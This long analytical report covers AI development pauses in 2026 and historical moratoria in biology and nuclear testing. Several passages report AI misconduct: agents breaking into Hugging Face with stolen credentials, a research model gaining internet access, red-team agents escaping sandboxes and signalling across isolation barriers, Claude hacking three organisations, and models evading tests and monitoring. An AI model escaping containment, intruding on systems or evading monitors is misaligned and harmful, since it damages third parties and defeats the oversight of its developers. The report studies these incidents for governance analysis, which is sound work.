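METR's investigation is the best evidence on whether generations are getting shorter. It found a growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying this means Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. If that is right, losing six weeks in late 2026 sets capability back as much as losing eleven or twelve weeks would have two years earlier.

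The figure is less certain than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known site, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR offers two explanations for the gap between the Anthropic and all-developer figures. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

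According to Infobae, METR warned that growth in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, and that the index could overstate the real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check. The index could also understate future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

Anthropic's own measurements, published in the system cards (technical documents) that accompany its models, fall short of a doubling. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic gave a speed-up of 1.5 or more in the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased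 models rule out that reading.

How much progress a pause holds back depends on whether the acceleration was a one-off jump or a lasting change in the rate. After a one-off jump, a week's pause holds back as much progress as it did before. After a lasting doubling of the rate, it holds back twice as much, and may soon hold back more. A year of data from one company is limited evidence for deciding between the two. However, according to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result.

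Staff estimates are far higher than either set of measurements. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain in one person's productivity does not speed up the whole company equally. For example, a programmer who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) similarly found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

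METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which allows a rough estimate of how much delay a waiting period can produce at present. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then without AI it would have risen only to about 1.2. By this estimate, taking every AI system away from Anthropic's researchers would slow their progress by a little under 40%. Doing so for 14 days would delay them by about five days. Anthropic's wait takes away only the newest model, so the delay must be shorter than that.

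The case for waiting periods therefore rests mainly on what AI may do later. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. METR also saw no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks in the next year, but its understanding of them changed several times during the investigation, and it has no confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

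### The overhang objection

The best-known argument against short pauses is that progress accumulates while they last. *Pause For Thought*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, describes this argument in its account of a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. AI improves because chips get faster and cheaper and because researchers find better methods. A six-month pause would not slow progress in chips and would only slightly slow progress in methods. When it ended, every company would rush to train models using six months of accumulated improvements, and AI would advance in one leap instead of gradually. Gradual progress seems safer because developers can find and fix faults while the systems are still fairly simple.

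The debaters also had a simpler objection. Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, in which case c in the formula would be 1 and the net delay would be zero. This objection is much weaker now. Anthropic alone finished three frontier models between July and October 2026, so a six-week stop to all training would almost certainly interrupt a training run.

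A company may accumulate chips during a short pause, but it ends up with roughly as many as it would have had without one, because companies usually order chips long in advance and a pause of a few weeks is unlikely to change their orders. The chips alone can therefore bring the company back to where it would have been, but not beyond. A pause lasting years might well reduce orders, because companies have less reason to buy chips they cannot use for training.

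The problem is worse for a long pause. If countries agreed to hold back AI for years while the number of chips kept growing, those chips could enable very fast progress as soon as the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project calls them "dry tinder" and has proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" as part of an international deal to address this risk. It considers such a mechanism less important for a pause in one country, which could not last as long.

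It is harder to say how far methods advance without large training runs. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and some ideas show their benefits only in large models. One version of the AI Futures Project's proposal relies on this by requiring companies to spend 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on published safety research, which leaves 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. Even with that help, capabilities experiments would have only a small fraction of their usual computing power.

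A pause that stops only pretraining prevents much less progress. Most of Anthropic's recent acceleration probably came from AI assistance with research, which could continue during such a pause. The share of progress that continues is therefore probably higher in 2026 than it was in 2023, when models could do little research work. A pretraining pause and a wait before internal use work better together than either does alone, because the wait covers some of the research that the pause does not.

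The danger of the leap depends on the length of the pause. Suppose a company releases a new model every 120 days and horizons double every four months, so each model has about twice the horizon of the last. If a six-week pause delays the next model and the company then catches up completely, that model has 2.5 times the horizon of the last. After a six-month pause, it has 5.6 times. The six-week pause makes the step somewhat larger than usual, but the six-month pause skips a whole generation, so the company can't learn from the faults of the model in between.

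Complete recovery is also the worst case, because a company that recovers only part of the loss makes a smaller leap and has a larger net delay. A regulator could reduce the leap further by limiting the size of the first training runs after the pause. The overhang objection is therefore strong against a six-month halt spent only waiting, but fairly weak against a six-week one. It would be strong against the shorter halt too if AI systems were producing a new generation every ten days, since six weeks would then cover four generations instead of a third of one.

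### What safety work fits into a few weeks

Of Amodei's four priorities for the extra time, operations is best suited to a short pause, because engineers already know how to do much of the work and extra staff can speed it up. Anthropic says it found and fixed security issues during its delay, which is an example of this kind of work.

Thorough outside testing takes longer than a short wait allows. METR's investigation of Anthropic ran for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews with staff. A 14-day wait would have ended less than a fifth of the way through the investigation, and a six-week pause a little past halfway. Only a wait near the upper end of Amodei's 60 to 90 days would have been long enough. A larger team could work faster, and evaluators already inside a company would not have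 to start from nothing, so later investigations may be shorter. Running a set of existing tests on a new model is a smaller job, and 14 days may be enough for it. But powerful models may evade tests, and checking whether one has done so takes longer.

Nobody can promise results from alignment and interpretability research by a set date. In six weeks, researchers can finish a planned experiment or repeat one on a new model, but they cannot count on discovering how to keep a much more capable system under control. A single short pause therefore adds little to the odds of a research breakthrough, and anyone seeking delay for that purpose has to argue for a year or more, as Amodei does.

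Short waits can also help alignment research if, like Anthropic's, they exempt safety work. The participants in the 2023 debate noted that this research goes better with more advanced models to experiment on. Researchers can study the new model during a wait after training, but during a pause before pretraining they have only the existing models.

### Early or late

If a government or company can pause AI development for only a limited time, the timing matters. One position in the 2023 debate, the "surgical pause", was to save the pause until just before dangerous AI arrives. Researchers would then have the most capable models to study, and the delay would come when the danger was greatest.

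The AI Futures Project agrees with much of this. It cares most about slowing down in the later part of the period when AI takes over AI research, because going too fast is riskier then and the AI systems of that time could help with alignment and governance. It illustrates the stakes with guessed numbers. At full speed, 18 months would separate AI that fully automates coding from AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover would be 75%. Careful pacing might reduce that chance to around 40%.

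The type of measure affects when the extra time comes. Requiring companies to spend a constant share of their computing power on other things slows every stage by a similar factor. At half speed, a twelve-month stage takes 24 months and a later one-month stage takes two, so twelve of the thirteen extra months come early, when they are least useful. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the limits on computing power at lower levels of capability, and slower progress at higher ones.

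An early delay also postpones the dangerous period without necessarily lengthening it. If everything happens a month later but at the same speed, the extra month helps with things that improve over time regardless of AI progress, such as laws, trained inspectors and better security, but not with work that needs highly capable models. The AI Futures Project's model is consistent with this, since starting a pause earlier adds more time before AI automates coding and less time after.

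It is hard to recognise the right moment to begin a pause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If horizons double every four months, they had nearly doubled by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the group's findings as showing that Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" had been crossed. If experts with access to internal data need months to agree on whether a company has reached a threshold, a pause meant to begin at that threshold may begin a model generation late.

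The AI Futures Project raises the same worry about its own preferred trigger, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. By the time everybody agrees that this has happened, AI may have passed more dangerous milestones, or the government may have changed its mind about pausing. An early measure sets a precedent and gives officials practice, but it may use up some of a country's lead over its rivals.

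Much of the disagreement comes from different forecasts. The group's members have median dates for Automated Coder between 2027 and 2030. Mowshowitz, extrapolating naively from METR's results, says full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. If he is right, there is hardly any difference left between pausing early and pausing late, and a government that wants a pause ready in time has to start preparing at once. If Automated Coder doesn't arrive until 2030, a hard pause in 2026 would use up political support and money to delay models that are much less dangerous than later ones.

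Some members of the AI Futures Project think aggressive pacing now is clearly good in expectation, while others think it is neutral or only weakly good. All favour starting a moderate version immediately to learn how to run a stricter one. For the rule on safety research, they would begin by reserving about 5% of each company's computing power, which is low enough to do no harm even if companies used all of it to improve capabilities.

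## What happened when AI companies were asked to pause, and when they did?

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one.

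The requested pause covered only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, so laboratories could have kept selling GPT-4, improving smaller models and doing research. The letter did not define "more powerful", but the institute suggested using the computing power used in training as a proxy.

More than 30,000 people signed the open letter, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign it.

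None of the leading laboratories announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it released in December and presented as better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked, but not because of the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. Someone who looked only at OpenAI's new models could have mistaken an ordinary gap between training runs for a successful pause. A year after the letter, the institute observed that companies had invested vast sums in infrastructure for training ever larger systems.

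The letter probably affected politics more than training. Commentators credited it with making governments treat AI as urgent, and within three months one signatory, the investor Ian Hogarth, was leading the British government's taskforce on advanced AI. Some of the letter's other requests, such as outside audits and tracking of large amounts of computing power, later appeared in laws and company policies. It is hard to say how much of this the letter caused, because GPT-4 was alarming people at the same time.

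People declined to support the letter for very different reasons. Bill Gates did not think asking one group to pause would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who fears that misaligned AI could cause human extinction, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite pause. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) notes that Amodei dismissed the letter as premature even while calling for a slowdown in September 2026.

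### Promises to stop if safety falls behind

Six months after the letter, Anthropic made a conditional promise instead. The Next Web describes its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy as containing a pledge never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. Such a promise has no start date or fixed length. It places little burden on the company until a model becomes dangerous enough to trigger it, and then training stops until the safeguards are ready. Its weakness was that Anthropic decided which safeguards were adequate.

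Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors continued. This is the usual argument against slowing down alone in a race. According to The Next Web, the new version commits Anthropic only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. If every company promises only to match the others, they can all keep their promises with very weak safeguards.

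Later promises also had conditions that might never be met. In June, Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, calls "a pledge that never has to be kept". In November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he expects Anthropic to notice if that were true, or why it would then stop. He also wants Amodei to say whether a full pause would be desirable if all relevant parties joined.

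Anthropic held a model back despite its weaker policy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. The delay began in the month Anthropic dropped its pledge and lasted until June. Amodei estimated that Anthropic lost a significant part of a several-month lead as a result. He said this in October, months after the delay ended, so the delay could not have encouraged competitors to slow down at the time.

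By the end of August 2026, employees at several frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes "pacing" as the milder term the companies had settled on. Anthropic said that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed, and indicated that it might do more to slow development in future. Employees' signatures do not oblige a company to act, but they make it harder for its managers to claim that only outsiders want a slower pace.

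### The pauses of 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused several kinds of work. Each company acted on its own.

| Measure | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Exit condition | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Some later training of its newest models | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's own decision | Work outside those training runs |
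| OpenAI, September | A research model gained internet access | Later training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests and repairs, judged by OpenAI | Security tests with AI agents |
| Anthropic, external cyber evaluations | Claude hacked three organisations | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models | No end date given on 31 August | None announced | Internal tests, after a brief stop |
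| Anthropic, higher-risk training | Unauthorised actions by Claude | Training in higher-risk environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision | Other training |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | No incident; a higher safety standard | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, November to January | January, if Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Smaller-scale research |
| Anthropic, release pause | Misuse filters not good enough for more capable models | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better filters, judged by Anthropic | Sales of existing models |
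| Anthropic, waiting period | A newly trained model advances the frontier | Use of that model for capabilities research | 14 days for each model | The 14 days pass | Safety research, once Anthropic approves the model for internal use |

### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (later training in which a model learns from rewards) for models it was preparing to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run on 28 August.

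Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a good sign. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she argued that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than waiting for a fixed period. The August pause does not seem to have given OpenAI enough time. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access.

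OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI reported this on 23 October, three weeks later.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses, barred internet access and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also says it found no "route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while concealing their activity". This assurance is limited because it does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or that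 monitors would notice.

Outsiders can confirm one result, a flaw the agents found in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Brotli project has since released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. Much less is known about OpenAI's internal repairs. On 22 October, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, one of which could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

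KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

### Anthropic's halts after the summer break-ins

Anthropic's first pauses also followed incidents. According to KTVU, its staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and concluded that Claude had hacked three outside organisations. Anthropic then stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. Gizmodo notes that the company's announcement gave no date for resuming them. Anthropic also briefly stopped its internal tests, then restarted them after measures such as fixing weaknesses in the sealed test environments. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

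Stopping an evaluation is different from stopping training. It removes the danger of the test itself, but outsiders learn less about what unreleased models can do while the evaluation is stopped. If development continues in the meantime, the pause may delay safety work more than it delays AI development.

Axios reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pretraining researchers security work. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team could return to its old job only after meeting security criteria that Anthropic itself had set, rather than on a fixed date.

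Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called these changes a good first step. He told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing. OpenAI's escape in September, less than three weeks later, supports his point about missing controls.

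### A six-week delay without an incident

Anthropic says it delayed pretraining because it decided that the next generation of models needed better security and alignment than the company had at the time.

Anthropic has described the resulting work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical staff moved indefinitely from model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were to follow. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* adds that the company set up restricted computing environments to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. It was also replacing outside software with its own and reviewing its training data. These changes may matter more than the 18,000-plus security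 fixes because they will still be in place after pretraining begins.

Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note that this research would offset some of the lost time, but by no means all.

Tech Trenches doubts that anyone could check the delay, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. But the same post contains the best evidence for the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did postpone something.

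A real delay may still do little to slow a company down. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining several models and would have spent the six weeks on their later training anyway. That is possible, given that Anthropic had finished training three models since July. An embedded evaluator could help settle the question by comparing the original schedule with the company's chip use before and during the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture as the organisations with evaluators inside Anthropic.

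The 14-day waiting period is also hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety and which counts as capabilities. Amodei calls the waiting period an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it.

### Why Anthropic released models in November despite its release pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Three weeks later, Amodei wrote that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models". This pause applies to models that are far enough along to launch, and it lasts until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, the automatic filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. The separate six-week delay applies to a model that Anthropic has not started to pretrain, though some headlines described it as a pause in releasing the next model.

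One possible explanation is that the release pause started after 9 November. Another is that it covers only models more capable than those already on sale, which would let Anthropic keep updating its existing products. Amodei's wording fits the second explanation better. Johnson quotes him as saying that the filters did not yet meet the standard that "more capable models require", and that the pause had delayed "some model launches". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also describes the recent Mythos and Fable releases as updates. Both explanations could be true, and Amodei's statement does not give a start date or list the affected models.

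In either case, the release pause did not stop Anthropic from releasing two new models to customers ten days before its shares began trading, though it may have kept more dangerous models off the market.

### What competitors did in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The article mocks Amodei's proposals and is a weak source, so the exact count is uncertain. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

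OpenAI's leaders responded to Anthropic's November announcement within hours. UA.News reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits might eventually restrain development, but they are not a matching delay.

Amodei expects good practices to spread partly through recruitment. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in those practices. Recruitment could also spread a pause, but probably not within days. The earlier pauses are poor evidence that companies copy one another, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each just had incidents of their own.

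Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and the delay set it back the full six weeks, it gave up half of that lead. It may have lost less ground to OpenAI, which also paused training twice, for a total of 25 days. Google's releases better illustrate what a company risks by pausing alone.

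Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what the company's training delay cost it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The prospectus had also disclosed the delay five weeks earlier, so the price may already have reflected much of its effect.

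### What the cases show about voluntary pauses

Companies have an ordinary business reason to pause after an incident. A developer whose agents are breaking into other companies' computers faces lawsuits and investigations and can't trust its own tests. It would probably stop the faulty process for a while even if it had no competitors and no concern about the pace of AI. The pauses after the summer's break-ins fit this explanation. They mostly covered the activity that had gone wrong, and work resumed once the company believed it had fixed the problem.

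Such pauses can still be useful. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses during the September pause, and the company might not have looked for them as thoroughly while training continued. But a company in a hurry to restart may fix the fault that caused the last incident and miss the one that will cause the next. OpenAI's experience between August and September is consistent with this, although a single repeat incident is weak evidence of how well the first pause worked.

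Anthropic's pretraining delay is better evidence that a company will give up time for safety, because no particular incident forced it to. Anthropic was still under some outside pressure. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. The prospectus had disclosed the delay more than three weeks before the protest, so the protest cannot have caused it, but the criticism from researchers may have contributed.

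So far, companies have accepted only pauses that left them with some of their lead. Even the four months for which Anthropic held back Mythos used up only part of its lead, by Amodei's estimate. Anthropic made one promise that could have required a much longer stop, but withdrew it before it was tested. This suggests that voluntary pauses work best when a company is comfortably ahead or has to make repairs anyway, and are least reliable when the danger calls for a long stop and a competitor is close behind.

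### Why they cannot show the effect of a legal pause

The companies in these cases chose when to pause, what to stop and when to start again, and they presumably chose measures they could bear. A law would also bind companies that didn't want to pause, possibly at the moment when pausing would hurt them most. Some would look for loopholes, move work abroad or lobby for an early end. Companies don't do any of this when they can lift their own pause, so the voluntary cases don't show how well a regulator could prevent it.

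The cases may also make pausing look harder than it would be under a law. Anthropic had to consider what Google and OpenAI would do during its six weeks. If all three had to stop at once, none would lose ground to the others, and they might accept a much longer pause than any would choose alone. Kaplan's argument against stopping unilaterally therefore does not apply to a rule that binds everyone.

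There is also no comparable company that did not pause. OpenAI and Anthropic differ from Google in products, computing power and recent incidents, so differences in what they released cannot be attributed to the pauses. Several of Anthropic's measures also overlapped with one another and with its share listing. The pretraining delay has no measurable result yet because the model it postponed does not exist. Once Anthropic finishes it, outsiders can estimate the net delay only if they learn when the company would otherwise have finished.

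## What made moratoria hold or fail in other fields?

The AI pauses of 2026 are too recent to show what happens in the years after a moratorium. Moratoria in biology and nuclear weapons have longer records, and their outcomes differ widely. Lasting rules replaced some of them. One ended in a rapid series of nuclear tests, and another, originally set for nine months, has lasted 34 years.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

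In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing recombinant DNA. They usually copied the new molecules inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had used the method to make *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference that year asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards.

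The Academy turned to the biochemist Paul Berg, whose committee published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) as an open letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. The committee asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other work could continue, though the committee urged care with animal DNA. It acknowledged that it was judging potential rather than demonstrated risks.

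The deferral had no end date and was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop the molecules from spreading. But the committee asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to have guidelines written, and it called for an international meeting early in 1975. Cohen and Boyer, the people best placed to do the experiments, were among the eleven signatories and so had agreed to wait.

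The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed", although many scientists protested. Nobody inspected laboratories, so the phrase can only mean that no breach came to light. Still, academic biologists had little reason to cheat, because they did research in order to publish it and could hardly have published a forbidden experiment.

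In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with several lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume with precautions. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. The lowest required lab coats and banned eating in the laboratory, and the highest required air locks and showers on leaving. The participants continued to defer a few experiments that no existing facility could contain, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

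The Asilomar conference could end most of the moratorium after seven months because biologists could breed weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The participants expected these bacteria to make the work safer by many orders of magnitude. For some experiments, the NIH guidelines of July 1976 required strains of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Until the guidelines were ready, scientists had the Asilomar recommendations to follow. The NIH paid for the vast majority of the research, so it could enforce its rules by withholding money. Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers were minimal.

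Congress enacted none of the legal controls on recombinant DNA research that legislators proposed in the 1970s, according to the National Library of Medicine, but the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass an ordinance. In July 1976 its council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments in the city, home to Harvard and MIT. It extended the halt by three months while a panel of residents studied the matter, and adopted the ordinance in February 1977.

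The 1974 moratorium also came before there was much money to be made. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method, in 1976. In 1977, *Science* reported that a university team in San Francisco had used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH approved it. The team was competing to copy the gene for insulin, a valuable product, though a single breach proves little.

### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

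In August 1958, Western and Soviet experts meeting in Geneva concluded that an international system could detect nuclear tests well enough to supervise a ban. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, Eisenhower (1958) then offered to suspend American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He was willing to renew the suspension each year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

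The offer gave ten weeks' notice, and both countries used the time to test. The Soviet Union tested intensively from late September to the end of October, and the United States had not finished its own series when it stopped. If a government announced an AI moratorium well in advance, companies would have the same reason to rush training runs before it began.

The moratorium nearly failed at the start. Soviet tests continued after talks opened on 31 October. A week later, in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said the tests released the United States from its offer, but he kept the suspension in place for the time being. Soviet testing stopped in November. If the American suspension had ended automatically at the first breach, there would have been no moratorium.

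The negotiators needed more than a year. Time reported that in 1959 the United States extended its suspension by two months, to 31 December, and Britain did the same. The Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did. By the end of the year, American and Soviet experts were quarrelling over whether seismic instruments could detect underground explosions. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) let the commitment expire and promised only to give notice before any new test.

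From January 1960, the nuclear testing moratorium had no agreed term and no inspections. France, which had never been part of it, exploded its first bomb that February. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held back until 1 September 1961, when the Soviet Union began a series of more than 40 tests in two months. President Kennedy said in *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (The White House, 1962) that the Soviets had prepared in secret for many months. He authorised underground tests within days, but the United States was not ready to test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviets resumed.

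Kennedy said the United States could not have stayed ready to test during the moratorium. Good scientists will not spend years preparing an experiment that may never take place, he argued, and the staff of a large laboratory cannot stay alert while waiting for another country to break its word. A moratorium therefore reduces the readiness of an honest party but not of one that plans to break it. Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision to resume atmospheric tests, so he had reason to stress the danger. Yet he conceded that the Soviet test series had not by itself given Moscow nuclear superiority.

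This moratorium does not fit the game-theory prediction that cooperation fails when both sides know the end date. Neither side resumed testing as the American end dates approached in October and December 1959, and the breach came long after the last of them. Both governments expected to keep negotiating, so neither treated those dates as the end of the relationship.

Kennedy vowed never again to offer an "uninspected moratorium". While talks continued in early 1963, he postponed underground tests in Nevada but ruled out another indefinite moratorium (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The treaty that followed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, which the two sides could not agree on how to verify. Underground testing continued for almost thirty more years.

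### The nine-month moratorium of 1992

By 1992 the Cold War was over. The Soviet Union had stopped nuclear testing in October 1990 and France in April 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). On 2 October 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a law that prohibited American tests for nine months, until 1 July 1993. The law then allowed a limited number of tests under certain conditions through September 1996, and prohibited all tests after that unless another country tested. According to the White House's *U.S. Policy on Nuclear Testing and a Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993), the limit was twelve tests, to improve safety and confirm reliability, and Congress wanted a full test ban negotiated by 1996.

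The United States never carried out any of the twelve tests. President Clinton extended the moratorium in July 1993, kept to it when China tested that October, and extended it again in later years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the date in the American law. The law may have hurried the negotiators, but they also faced a deadline from the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, who had called in 1995 for a test ban by 1996.

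In *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary* (2022), the former energy secretary credits the American law with prompting other countries to stop nuclear testing. That is too generous, since Moscow and Paris had stopped first. France then resumed testing for a last series in 1995 and 1996, and China finished its own tests in July 1996. Both countries signed the treaty after getting the test data they wanted.

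Under the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, the ban on US nuclear tests ends if a foreign state tests after 30 September 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea began testing in 2006, so the legal ban presumably lapsed in 1998. A year later, the US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Successive presidents nevertheless kept the moratorium as a policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025).

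The US moratorium on nuclear testing held partly because the weapons laboratories got other work. Since 1993, the government has paid them to check the arsenal with computer simulations and with experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The Congressional Research Service counts 34 such experiments. This work largely solves the staffing problem that Kennedy described, though the United States would still need two to three years to prepare a test.

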